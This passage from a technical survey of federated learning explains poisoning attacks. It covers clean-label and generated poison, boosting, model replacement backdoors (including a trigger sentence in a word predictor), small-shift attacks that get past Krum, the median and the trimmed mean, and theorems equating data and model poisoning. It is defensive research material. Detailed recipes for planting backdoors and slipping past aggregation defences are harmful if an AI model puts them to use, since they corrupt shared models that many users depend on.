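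Disguising poisoned data has no benefit in cross-device learning, because nobody else sees the examples on an attacker's phone. A crude relabelling is no more likely to be caught than a subtle edit. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider clean-label poisoning relevant only in cross-silo learning, where an organisation collects data from many people and may inspect it. For example, a patient or supplier who wants to poison a hospital's data has to get past the hospital's own checks.

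Bhagoji and colleagues exclude clean-label poisoning for the same reason, and also because the attacker would need the global model's parameters during training. This second reason holds only for an attacker who can only tamper with the data, because someone who has broken into a selected client can read the parameters there.

Clean-label attacks on tables of measurements can work without the model's parameters. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes an attack that replaces selected informative features with extreme values typical of malicious examples but leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker later makes the same replacements in malicious examples to make the model accept them as harmless, so the altered features act as a kind of trigger. The attack success rate rose with the number of compromised clients, while accuracy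 on clean data hardly changed.

### Generated poison

An attacker can generate new examples instead of altering real ones. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which two models train against each other. A *generator* produces an image for a requested label, and a *discriminator* learns to tell real image-label pairs from generated ones.

The attacker corrupts the discriminator's training data by giving real images of the source class the target label. Images of all other classes keep their own labels. The discriminator learns to accept the mislabelled pairs as genuine, so to fool it, the generator has to produce images that resemble the source class when given the target label. These images are therefore already mislabelled in the way the attacker wants.

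If the generator is trained too little, its images lack the features of the source class, so the global model doesn't learn to connect those features with the target label. If it is trained too much, its images become near-copies of real ones, and the attack turns back into ordinary label flipping, with a lower success rate. Liu and colleagues settled on 200 training rounds. They argue that changing both the image and the label keeps the malicious clients' models closer to the honest ones.

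The experiments covered steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures, with 20 clients, 40% of them malicious. In the main tests, the malicious clients didn't enlarge their updates, so the attack relied on the data alone. The average attack success rate was 83.97%, between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points above three earlier attacks. The abstract misreports this as a rate "83.97% higher than baseline methods".

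On the textures, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 80% with main-task accuracy close to 90%. That accuracy figure may leave out the attacked class, because if the six classes are equally common, misclassifying 80% of one class limits accuracy on the full test set to about 87%.

PoiCGAN beat plain label flipping most clearly when the server used a defence. Under Krum, on the textures, PoiCGAN succeeded 75% of the time, against 15% for the label-flipping attack of Tolpegin and colleagues. Under FLAME, a defence that clusters updates and adds noise, PoiCGAN succeeded on 56.5% of the power-line images and label flipping on 8.7%. These percentages match 13 and 2 images out of 23, so the gap is large but the sample is very small. Liu and colleagues also tried each defence on only one dataset.

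### Poisoning without an attacker

Accidental poisoning, which Wang and colleagues trace to noisy data collection, can do as much harm as an attack if the mistakes follow a pattern.

Scattered labelling mistakes do less harm than a targeted flip of the same number of labels, because they push the model towards many different wrong answers. Systematic mistakes are worse. If a hospital's software swaps the codes for two diagnoses, every affected record carries the other diagnosis's label, and the hospital behaves like a client under a label-flipping attack.

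A defence such as the one by Tolpegin and colleagues could flag that hospital but couldn't establish a motive. Blocking it would protect the model but also exclude all the hospital's correct records. In cross-silo learning, the server's operator can ask the organisation to check its labels, but in cross-device learning there is usually nobody to ask.

In *Poison to Detect*, honest clients flip some of their own labels to find out whether someone is making the model overfit to particular participants. Each client relabels part of its rarest class, which limits the damage. With ten classes, flipping half of the rarest class corrupts at most 5% of the client's data.

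## How does an attacker poison the update itself?

A model poisoner can send the server any update, but averaging dilutes it, and a robust aggregation rule may discard it if it is unusual. Since 2018, researchers have published attacks that address both problems. Most of these attacks fix a weakness in an earlier one.

### Boosting

Under federated averaging, the server multiplies each update by α, the client's share of the training examples in the round. With ten equal clients α is 0.1, so a malicious update loses nine tenths of its size. *Boosting* cancels the loss. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji and colleagues first trained the malicious client to give a chosen input the wrong label, which produced an update $\tilde\Delta$. The client then sent

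$$\Delta = \lambda\tilde\Delta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The server multiplies this by α, which gives $\tilde\Delta$ again, so the global model receives the malicious change at full size, along with the honest clients' contributions.

In the main test, all ten clients took part in every round, and one of them was malicious. The attacker's goal was to make the global model classify one Fashion-MNIST picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The model did so with 63% confidence in round 2 and 99% in round 4, while still learning to classify other pictures correctly.

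A server that inspected individual updates could have caught this. It could add each update to the global model on its own and test the result on a validation set, or it could measure how far each update lies from the others. The boosted update failed the accuracy test in every round, even with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore gave the malicious client a longer objective to minimise:

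$$\lambda L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,\lVert \Delta - \bar\Delta_{\text{prev}} \rVert$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the chosen input with its false label. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the error on the client's own clean data, which keeps the submitted model accurate. The last term, weighted by ρ, keeps the update close to the average honest update from the previous round. A client that takes part in every round can calculate that average from the change in the global model and its own contribution to that change.

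This version passed the accuracy test in 10 rounds out of 15. Bhagoji and colleagues then pursued the two aims in separate steps. The client takes a step towards the false label, boosts only that step, then takes ten steps to restore accuracy and bring the update closer to the honest ones, and repeats. The resulting updates were about as far from the honest updates as the honest updates were from each other, and the submitted model was nearly as accurate as the global model. Hiding the attack this way slowed it, with confidence in the false label at only 17% in round 2 and 88% in round 4. When the client also used the previous round to predict the other clients' updates and adjusted for them, confidence in those rounds rose to 47% and 100%.

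Boosting only the malicious step matters because boosting a whole update also harms the model's ordinary accuracy, as they found with an update computed from mislabelled copies. Large boosting factors are unnecessary against aggregation rules that do not average updates. Krum uses a single client's update unchanged, so a factor of 2 was enough, and Krum selected the malicious client in 26 of 40 rounds. With median aggregation, an unboosted update made the model give the wrong answer with nearly 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

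### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had published their own attack, model replacement, a few months earlier. They objected that the global model soon loses a boosted change, so the attacker has to take part in every round. A phone in a cross-device system may be selected only once. Model replacement is designed for that case and lets a single client substitute a complete model of its own for the global model in one round.

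Let $N$ be the number of clients in the whole system, $S_t$ the set selected in round $t$ and η the server's learning rate. The server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

which is a plain average when η equals $N$ divided by the number of selected clients. The attacker trains a model $X$ that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's own update, $\Delta_a$, gives

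$$\Delta_a = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

The formula 10*a* − 9 from the round with ten clients is the exact version of this, with 10 as the scaling factor $N/\eta$ and 9 as the sum of the honest updates. A real attacker cannot see the honest updates, so it leaves that sum out. The new global model is then not quite $X$ but

$$X + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k$$

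This is why the attack works best near convergence. Early in training, the honest clients are all learning the same common patterns, such as frequent words or basic shapes, so their updates add up to a large change to the model that partly overwrites the backdoor. Later, each client's update mostly reflects quirks of its own data, and the updates largely cancel out. They continue to do so in the rounds after the attack, so a late backdoor also lasts longer. In a word predictor trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted very early soon disappeared, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Bhagoji and colleagues call the strategy ineffective before convergence, which is the main argument for boosting only the malicious part of an update.

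An attacker that doesn't know $N$ or η can raise the scaling factor each time the server selects it and check how well the backdoor works in the next global model. The factor doesn't have to be exact, since smaller values still gave high backdoor accuracy and larger ones did not ruin the global model.

The experiments used two tasks. The CIFAR10 task had 100 clients, with ten selected per round, and the backdoor made the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or were in front of a striped wall. In the word prediction task, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to predict a particular word at the end of a particular sentence, for example "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

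One malicious client in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task, while data poisoning alone had no effect in a single round. On CIFAR10, backdoor accuracy then dipped and recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the dip to the low learning rate they used to keep $X$ close to the existing model, because honest clients training at a higher rate at first moved the global model out of the small region where the backdoor worked. The word predictor showed no dip, because 94% of its parameters represent individual words and clients change only those for words in their own data, so few honest clients changed the parameters for the words in a rare sentence.

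Attackers who controlled several clients did better over time. On CIFAR10, model poisoning with 1% of the clients was as effective as data poisoning with 20%. For word prediction, the paper's introduction compares 8 clients for model poisoning with 400 for data poisoning. The gap may be wider, because the figure in its results section for data poisoning is 2.5% of clients, or about 2,080.

A hundredfold update is conspicuous to a server that can see it. If the server only limits the length of updates to some value $S$, the attacker can train normally and then scale the result to exactly that length:

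$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - w_t \rVert}$$

To evade more elaborate detectors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues train the model to minimize the weighted sum $\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}}$. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and is not a share of the data. $L_{\text{class}}$ covers accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model is by the detector's criteria.

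A limit on the length of updates may stop one backdoor but let another through. The update for the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. The length was 37.3 when the sentence ended with the more common word "amazing", and 89.5 when it ended with the rarer "palatable".

The coordinate-wise median was a more serious obstacle. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that it protects against model replacement but argue that it reduces accuracy too much. With no attacker present, using the median lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

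### Small shifts inside the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a harmful update can be close to the honest ones, contrary to the assumption behind robust aggregation rules. Honest clients' updates differ slightly in every parameter, and an attacker can hide a harmful change within that variation.

Let $\mu_j$ be the mean of the honest values for parameter $j$ and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviation. The attacker estimates both from the clients it controls, and all of those clients then send

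$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

for every parameter. The only choice left is $z$. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. Their shared value becomes the median if at least 26 clients sit at or beyond it, so the attacker needs two honest clients with values further out. In general it needs

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

honest clients, where $n$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious ones. Assuming a normal distribution, Baruch and colleagues take the largest $z$ for which the share of values below it, $\phi(z)$, is less than $(n-s)/n$. Here that is 48/50, or 0.96, and $z$ is 1.75. The calculation is slightly optimistic, because it treats all 50 clients as honest. Counting only the 26 that are gives about 1.43.

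The same update gets past Krum, which favors updates that are close to others. If honest values vary independently, the expected squared difference between two honest clients on one parameter is $2\sigma_j^2$. The expected squared difference between the malicious value and an honest one is $(1 + z^2)\sigma_j^2$, which is smaller whenever $z$ is below 1. A malicious update with a small shift is therefore closer to the honest updates, on average, than they are to each other.

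Small shifts do real harm because they affect every parameter and always point the same way. When Baruch and colleagues shifted all the parameters on all the clients by half a standard deviation, CIFAR10 accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. With 20% of 51 clients malicious and $z = 1$, the model lost the following share of its accuracy:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Average | 28% |
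| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean of the updates it selects. The plain average offers no protection against boosting, but it did best against these small shifts. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas a rule that selects a malicious update applies the whole shift.

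An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the spread of honest clients' updates. The attacker trains a backdoored model, then moves any parameter outside $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$ back to the nearest edge of that range. With 12 of 51 clients malicious and $z = 0.2$, a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern on CIFAR10 images worked 81% of the time under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under the plain average.

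These results come from ordinary distributed training, in which each client holds a random portion of one dataset. Baruch and colleagues considered this setting harder to attack than one with non-IID data, because the honest updates agree more closely.

### Optimising against a known rule

Adding $z\sigma_j$ to every parameter ignores the direction in which honest training is moving each one. If training is raising a parameter, the attack raises it further, which may not harm the model. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) took this direction into account and computed malicious updates for the aggregation rule in use.

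Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would increase in this round without an attack and −1 if it would decrease. With $w$ as the global model that the server would compute without the attack and $w'$ as the one it computes with it, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\Delta'_1, \dots, \Delta'_m} \; s^{\top}(w - w')$$

This resembles the data poisoner's problem, except that the attacker chooses the updates directly instead of looking for a dataset that would produce them, and counts only movement against the direction of training as success. Defining success this way made a large difference against the median and the trimmed mean, but not against Krum.

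For the trimmed mean, the solution is for every malicious client to send a value below the lowest honest one if honest training is raising the parameter. The server discards these values, but the attack still works because the server also discards the highest honest ones. Suppose eight honest clients send 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, with a mean of 1, and two malicious clients each send 0.2. With *m* = 2, the server discards both malicious values and the two highest honest ones, and the mean of the remaining six is 0.82. Sending −1,000 would have given the same result, so the attacker can stay close to the honest range, where its values look less suspicious, without weakening the attack.

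To attack Krum, one malicious client shifts every parameter of the current global model by λ, in the direction opposite to the one training would move it, and sends the result. The other malicious clients send near-copies, which count as close neighbours and improve the shifted model's score. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the shifted model then has to be reasonably close to only 59 honest clients' models. The attacker sets λ to an upper limit, then keeps halving it until its own simulation of Krum selects the shifted model.

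The attacker would need to know every honest update to run these calculations exactly. Fang and colleagues treated that case as an upper bound and also tested an attacker that sees only its own 20 clients and estimates the other clients' updates from what its own would honestly have sent. For the trimmed mean on MNIST, this attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters. The table gives error rates for neural networks on moderately non-IID data, with 20 of 100 clients compromised and all 100 taking part in every round.

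| Aggregation rule | Attacker's knowledge | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | No attack | 11% | 16% |
| Krum | Own clients | 75% | 90% |
| Krum | All clients | 77% | 91% |
| Trimmed mean | No attack | 6% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | Own clients | 14% | 26% |
| Trimmed mean | All clients | 23% | 28% |
| Median | No attack | 6% | 9% |
| Median | Own clients | 28% | 21% |
| Median | All clients | 32% | 29% |

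Random noise about as large as the honest updates had almost no effect, so the harm came from the direction of the malicious updates. Krum was by far the weakest of the three rules, probably because it lets a single client determine the whole model. On MNIST, the attack became effective only once the attacker controlled more than about 10% to 15% of the clients.

An attack tailored to one rule can be useless against another. On a simpler MNIST model, the version designed for the trimmed mean left the error under Krum unchanged at 14%. The version designed for Krum raised the error under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr followed this work with two attacks called Min-Max and Min-Sum, which push the update against the honest average, the signs of that average or the standard deviations of the parameters.

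### Projected gradient ascent

All of these untargeted attacks are designed to move the global model away from where honest training would take it. But moving it further doesn't always do more damage, because many parameters hardly affect the model's outputs. An attack that shifts all parameters equally therefore wastes much of the change it makes. This weakens the attack most under norm bounding, which limits the total length of the update.

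Shejwalkar and colleagues aimed at the error itself. The malicious client starts from the current global model θ and runs training in reverse, so that each step increases the loss:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \theta' + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

where η is now the client's own learning rate and $L$ is the loss on clean data. The resulting update, $\theta' - \theta$, points towards a worse model but may be far too long for the server to accept. The attacker therefore adjusts its length to suit the aggregation rule. Against norm bounding with threshold τ, for instance, it can use the entire allowance by sending

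$$\Delta' = \tau\,\frac{\theta' - \theta}{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}$$

This rescaling is the "projection" in the name. It is much simpler than solving a separate problem for each rule, because only the length has to change.

With plain averaging and 0.01% of clients compromised, model poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase (shopping records), and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10. But with robust aggregation rules, compromising even 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues had set out to build stronger attacks than earlier ones, but concluded that simple defences are enough in practice.

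### Attacks that add up over many rounds

Fang and colleagues' attack chooses its direction afresh in every round, so its pushes can cancel out. It pushes each parameter against the current direction of training, which often reverses from one round to the next near convergence. A hundred pushes of size 1 with random signs typically leave a parameter only about 10 from where it started, whereas a hundred pushes in the same direction move it by 100.

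*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (CVPR 2025) describes an attack in which the malicious updates stay consistent between rounds. This also suits attackers with little information, because they can keep their updates in a fixed direction without knowing what the honest clients are sending.

In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues combine accumulation over rounds with a newer way to hide malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. They treat every defence as a boundary around the updates the server trusts. The boundary is hard if the server ignores everything outside it, as with Multi-Krum and the median, and soft if the server gradually reduces an update's influence. An update just inside the boundary can still move the global model slightly in a harmful direction, and these shifts add up.

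The attacker cannot see the centre of the honest updates in the current round, so it uses the server's combined update from the previous round, $c$, as an approximation. For a hard boundary, it looks for a starting update $u$ among those that clients have actually computed, by minimising

$$1 - \cos(u, c) + \gamma\,\lVert u - c \rVert$$

subject to two conditions. The angle between $u$ and $c$ must stay below a set limit, so that the update appears to agree with the others, and the distance between them must be at least $M$, so that it has some effect. The attacker then flips the signs of some of the update's entries, at rates that it varies from round to round.

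Zhao and colleagues tested the attack in a cross-device setting. For CIFAR10, they used 1,000 clients and selected a tenth of them in each of 2,000 rounds. They compared the attack with six other attacks, including Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum. The table gives the CIFAR10 error rates for some of the 13 aggregation rules they tried. An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing.

| Aggregation rule | Most damaging earlier attack | Boundary-adaptive attack |
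|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 73.9% | 90.0% |
| Median | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| FoolsGold | 27.3% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 90.0% | 45.6% |
| RoseAgg | 43.6% | 19.9% |
| FLAME | 76.5% | 17.9% |

FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to each other, and RoseAgg is a 2024 defence against colluding attackers. The new attack reduced the model's accuracy to chance under seven of the 13 rules, but it did little damage under RoseAgg and FLAME, and Min-Max did twice as much damage as the new attack under Multi-Krum. An attacker that doesn't know the server's rule would therefore have no clear best choice of attack.

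The older attacks had uneven results in this setting. Little Is Enough left the error at 3.7% on MNIST under plain averaging but raised it to 83.5% on CIFAR10 under Multi-Krum. The comparison is hard to apply to a real system because Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, and that these may be compromised or fake. They also let the malicious clients collude, which the attack in *XFED* (2026) does not require.

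## Is data poisoning just a weaker form of model poisoning?

Data poisoning can be considered a special case of model poisoning. A data poisoner can send only the updates that the official training program produces from a poisoned dataset. A model poisoner controls the client's software, so it can run the same program on the same dataset and send the result. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, state explicitly that Byzantine clients can send any update a data poisoner can.

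The argument works for any model and any aggregation rule, provided both attackers control the same clients and know the same things. In practice they often don't, because tampering with data usually takes less access than tampering with software. The argument also doesn't prove that the model poisoner gains anything from its extra freedom, because the two attacks would be equally strong if data could produce every possible update.

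### Which updates can data produce?

If a client takes one training step on one example, its update is the negative gradient of the loss on that example, multiplied by the learning rate.

In linear regression with one parameter $w$, the model predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ whose label is $y$. The loss is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ and its gradient is

$$(wx - y)\,x$$

An attacker who wants the gradient to equal $g$ can choose $x = 1$ and $y = w - g$. In the round with ten clients, the model poisoner sent −19 to turn the average from 1 to −1. If $w$ is 0 and the learning rate is 1, the example $x = 1$, $y = -19$ makes an unmodified training program send the same −19. With many parameters, the input $x = g$ and the label $y = w \cdot g - 1$ produce the gradient $g$, whatever vector the attacker chooses.

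This trick requires knowledge of $w$ and unrestricted labels. If the program rejects inputs and labels outside the range from −1 to 1, no example can produce a gradient larger than 1 when $w$ is 0.

Logistic regression has a limit of this kind built in. The label is either 1 or −1, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(y\,w\cdot x)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the gradient is

$$-\,\sigma(-y\,w\cdot x)\;y\,x$$

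The factor σ always lies between 0 and 1, so if no input is longer than $B$, the gradient from one example is shorter than $B$, whatever its label. A false label has the most effect on an example that the model classifies confidently, where flipping the label raises σ from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Within this limit on length, the attacker can point the gradient in any direction by choosing $x$.

More training steps make a longer update, which is why the number of flipped examples mattered so much in the experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues. A client that takes 240 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and inputs of length at most 1 can move the model by up to 24, while a model poisoner can send an update of length 1,000 without training.

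Their example of the function $\max(x, y)$ also shows a limit on direction. Apart from ties, each data point gives slopes of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the average over a dataset is $(p, 1-p)$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, and neither slope can be negative. Many neural networks apply a similar function, $\max(z, 0)$, at every unit.

Nobody has a usable description of the gradients that data can produce in a deep network. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) distinguishes three nested sets: all vectors, the gradients that some input could produce, and the gradients that a valid input could produce. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers, whereas a network can have millions of parameters, so a single image can reach only a small part of the space of possible gradients. Adding more images makes more gradients reachable, but the one the attacker wants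 may still not be among them.

### A theorem in the other direction

These examples concern a single training step. An attacker usually cares more about the final model, and poisoned data can affect that as much as direct control of the update can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for *personalised* federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model alongside the global one.

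Let ρ be the global model, $\theta_k$ the personal model of client $k$ and $D_k$ its data. Training minimises

$$\sum_k L_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_k \lVert \rho - \theta_k \rVert^2$$

The first sum fits each personal model $\theta_k$ to its owner's data. The second, the regularisation term, pulls the personal models and the global model ρ towards each other. As λ grows, the personal models are forced closer together and the system approaches ordinary federated learning. In each round, a client updates $\theta_k$ and sends the gradient of its regularisation term with respect to ρ, which is $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_k)$. The server adds up these gradients and moves ρ a small step in the opposite direction.

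In a *gradient attack*, one client sends whatever gradients it likes. The attack *converges* if those gradients settle down to a fixed value over time. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Every client's loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minimum other than the best one.
- The server's learning rate is constant.
- The regularisation is the squared distance above, the plain distance or a smoothed version of it.
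- The system achieves *local PAC\* learning*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that the definition ignores computing time. Each honest client has a preferred model and labels its data accordingly, perhaps with some noise. If it supplies enough data, its personal model must, with high probability, end up as close to the preferred model as anyone could ask, whatever data the other clients hold.

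The theorem applies to any target for the global model, with the other clients' data held fixed. A converging gradient attack can bring the global model to the target if and only if, for every margin ε > 0, the malicious client could bring it within ε of the target by following the protocol on some dataset.

The proof uses an intermediate *model attack*, in which the client reports the same made-up personal model every round and otherwise behaves normally.

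To turn a gradient attack into a model attack, the attacker looks at the gradient $g_\infty$ on which the attack settles and finds a personal model that would produce it. With squared distance and target $\theta^\dagger$, that model is

$$\theta^{\text{fake}} = \theta^\dagger - \frac{g_\infty}{2\lambda}$$

because a client holding it would send $2\lambda(\theta^\dagger - \theta^{\text{fake}}) = g_\infty$ when the global model is at the target.

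To turn the model attack into data poisoning, the attacker labels many examples as the fake model would. Local PAC\* learning then guarantees that the official program learns a personal model very close to the fake one. A small error in the personal model causes only a small error in the global model, so the global model ends up close to the target. The reverse conversions are easy because a model attacker can report the personal model that poisoned data would have produced, and a gradient attacker can send the corresponding gradients.

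The ten clients from earlier illustrate the construction. Suppose each model is a single number, and nine honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 1. Under squared distance, the global model settles at the average of the ten personal models. To bring the global model to −1, the tenth client needs a personal model of −19. In linear regression, the client can get this model by labelling every input $x$ with $-19x$ and then training honestly.

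The theorem also covers logistic regression, despite the limit $B$ on each example's gradient, because Farhadkhani and colleagues define a client's loss as the sum over its examples instead of their average. Ten times as many examples can therefore produce ten times the gradient, and the theorem puts no limit on the number of examples. A cap on the number per client, like the one Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, would limit the client's total gradient.

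Because of the equivalence, impossibility results for Byzantine clients also apply to poisoned data. Suppose nine clients prefer the model 0 and a tenth prefers the model 1. If the tenth is malicious, the right answer is 0, since all the honest clients agree on it. If one of the other nine is malicious, the right answer is the honest average, 1/9. The server sees the same data in both cases, so an algorithm that gets the first case right is off by 1/9 in the second. In general, if $F$ of $N$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. A malicious client can cause this error with ordinary software and data that reflects a different preference.

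### From a gradient attack to 2,000 images

To put the theorem into practice, Farhadkhani and colleagues designed the *counter-gradient attack*. The malicious client first works out what the others sent in the previous round. It knows the learning rate η, the last two global models and its own last gradient $g^{t-1}$, so the sum of the other clients' gradients was

$$\hat g = \frac{\rho^{t-1} - \rho^t}{\eta} - g^{t-1}$$

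It then assumes that the others will send the same again and chooses the gradient that would take the global model straight to the target:

$$g^t = \frac{\rho^t - \theta^\dagger}{\eta} - \hat g$$

The estimate is one round out of date, but the global model provably converges to the target if the distance is squared, the losses are convex and smooth, and the learning rate is small enough.

The test used a linear classifier on MNIST. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each, and one malicious client wanted the global model to classify each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, which would give it an accuracy of zero. The attack succeeded under squared distance but failed under plain distance. Unlike squared distance, plain distance limits every client's gradient to length λ, much as norm bounding limits updates.

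Converting the attack into data under squared distance took more care. The fake model may have to be extreme, as −19 was, and most labelled examples carry little information about how extreme it is. In logistic regression with one parameter, models of −10 and −19 both give the input $x = 1$ the label −1 more than 99.99% of the time. At $x = 0.1$ they do so 73% and 87% of the time, so examples are far more informative near the point where both labels are equally likely. The attackers therefore took random images, shifted them so that the fake model assigned all ten digits about equal probability, added a little noise and drew the labels from the fake model's probabilities.

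With 2,000 such images, the global model learned the complete relabelling. Farhadkhani and colleagues report this as 3.3% of the total database, but it is 3.3% of the honest data and 3.2% of the total. Both figures understate the attacker's influence, because the attacker was one of eleven clients and squared distance gives every client's personal model the same weight. The images also contained pixel values that no real image could have. A version of the attack restricted to valid pixel values worked equally well but needed far more images.

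In linear regression under squared distance, a single poisoned example can move the global model exactly to any target. Its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients, and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so anyone who could inspect the data would notice it. The attacker can instead use inputs of ordinary size, but then needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of clients.

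### What the theorem leaves out

Deep networks are the most important exclusion. Their losses are not convex, and they generally fail the condition that Farhadkhani and colleagues use to establish local PAC\* learning. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so a client's data cannot determine a single preferred set of parameters. The theory applies if every layer except the last is fixed in advance, and a similar attack succeeded on the last layer of a network for CIFAR10. But the attacker must then find, for instance with a generative model, an input that the fixed layers convert into a chosen list of numbers.

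The theorem guarantees that some dataset will work but sets no limit on its size, so it also does not cover a phone with 24 examples or a program that reads only the first 200. The right dataset depends on what the other clients hold, too. In the construction above, the attacker learns this from $g_\infty$, the value an actual gradient attack settles on. An attacker who can only edit files before training starts would have to estimate it some other way.

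The theorem requires attacks to converge, which rules out a client that keeps changing its behaviour. Because equivalence depends only on the global model that an attack converges to, two attacks can be equivalent even if one takes a single round and the other takes a thousand. Model replacement is valuable to an attacker because it works in one round, and the theorem gives no reason to think that data poisoning could match that speed. The theorem also assumes a constant learning rate, which excludes the common practice of lowering the rate during training.

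The equality also depends on the server, which adds up the gradients it receives but ignores any that no personal model could have produced. Under squared distance every gradient passes this check, but under plain distance the check limits the gradient attacker to gradients of length λ, so part of the equality comes from restraining the stronger attacker. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the analysis does not extend to servers with robust aggregation rules.

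### Inverting gradients in a neural network

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether data can imitate a gradient attack on networks that the theorem does not cover. They borrowed a technique from privacy research called *gradient inversion*, which reconstructs private training images by searching for images that would have produced an observed gradient. The poisoner instead starts from a malicious gradient and adjusts the pixels of its images until their gradient is as close to the malicious one as possible. An image that matches the malicious gradient may not exist, whereas a privacy attacker knows that a match exists because a real image produced the observed gradient.

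For a fair comparison, both attackers had the same information and opportunities. Each knew the network's current parameters, the aggregation rule and how the model was updated, and had some clean data of its own. Each could prepare a new attack before every training step. The only difference was that the model poisoner sent gradients and the data poisoner sent labeled images.

They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR10 and tried three attacks. Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient so that training increases the error, and the orthogonal attack turns it by 90 degrees so that training makes no progress. The third attack was Little Is Enough, with the size of the shift chosen to do the most harm.

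Against ordinary gradient descent with plain averaging, all three gradient attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, when only 1% of the contributions to each step were malicious. When the attacker instead sent poisoned images with valid pixel values, still at 1%, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack at most slowed training slightly, but Little Is Enough made training diverge in three of its four runs. Bouaziz and colleagues call this the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network completely useless.

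The attack also got past Multi-Krum. When the rule was set to tolerate 10% malicious contributions and 5% were malicious, it accepted 91% of the poisoned images made with Little Is Enough, and accuracy fell drastically.

The imitation failed against Adam, a widely used training method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The table shows the classifier's best validation accuracy with Adam and plain averaging, which was 67.1% without an attack.

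| Attack | Sent as gradients, 1% malicious | Sent as images, 1% | Sent as gradients, 20% | Sent as images, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 66.4% | 10.0% | 61.2% |
| Orthogonal | 9.9% | 66.4% | 10.1% | 62.5% |
| Little Is Enough | 10.2% | 66.3% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The images did slow training down. When the malicious share was 20%, the classifier needed between 17 and 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, up from 4 without an attack. But the gradients the images were made to imitate destroyed the model even at 1%, which suggests that the images could not reproduce what made those gradients harmful.

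Restricting the images weakened the attack further. It did the most damage when the inputs could be any numbers, less when they had to be valid images, and the least when they had to stay close to real photographs. We would expect this order because each restriction limits the attacker to a subset of the gradients that were reachable before.

The experiment is a worst case for the defender. A federated client usually takes many training steps between rounds, so an attacker who sees the global model only once a round and can edit only the data would need a dataset that steers all those steps. Someone who corrupts the data once, before training begins, cannot carry out the attack. Bouaziz and colleagues show that, in some settings, data can do as much harm as a gradient attack if the attacker has the knowledge and timing that normally only a model poisoner has, although even then the images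 were less reliable than the gradients.

### Does the extra freedom help against a robust server?

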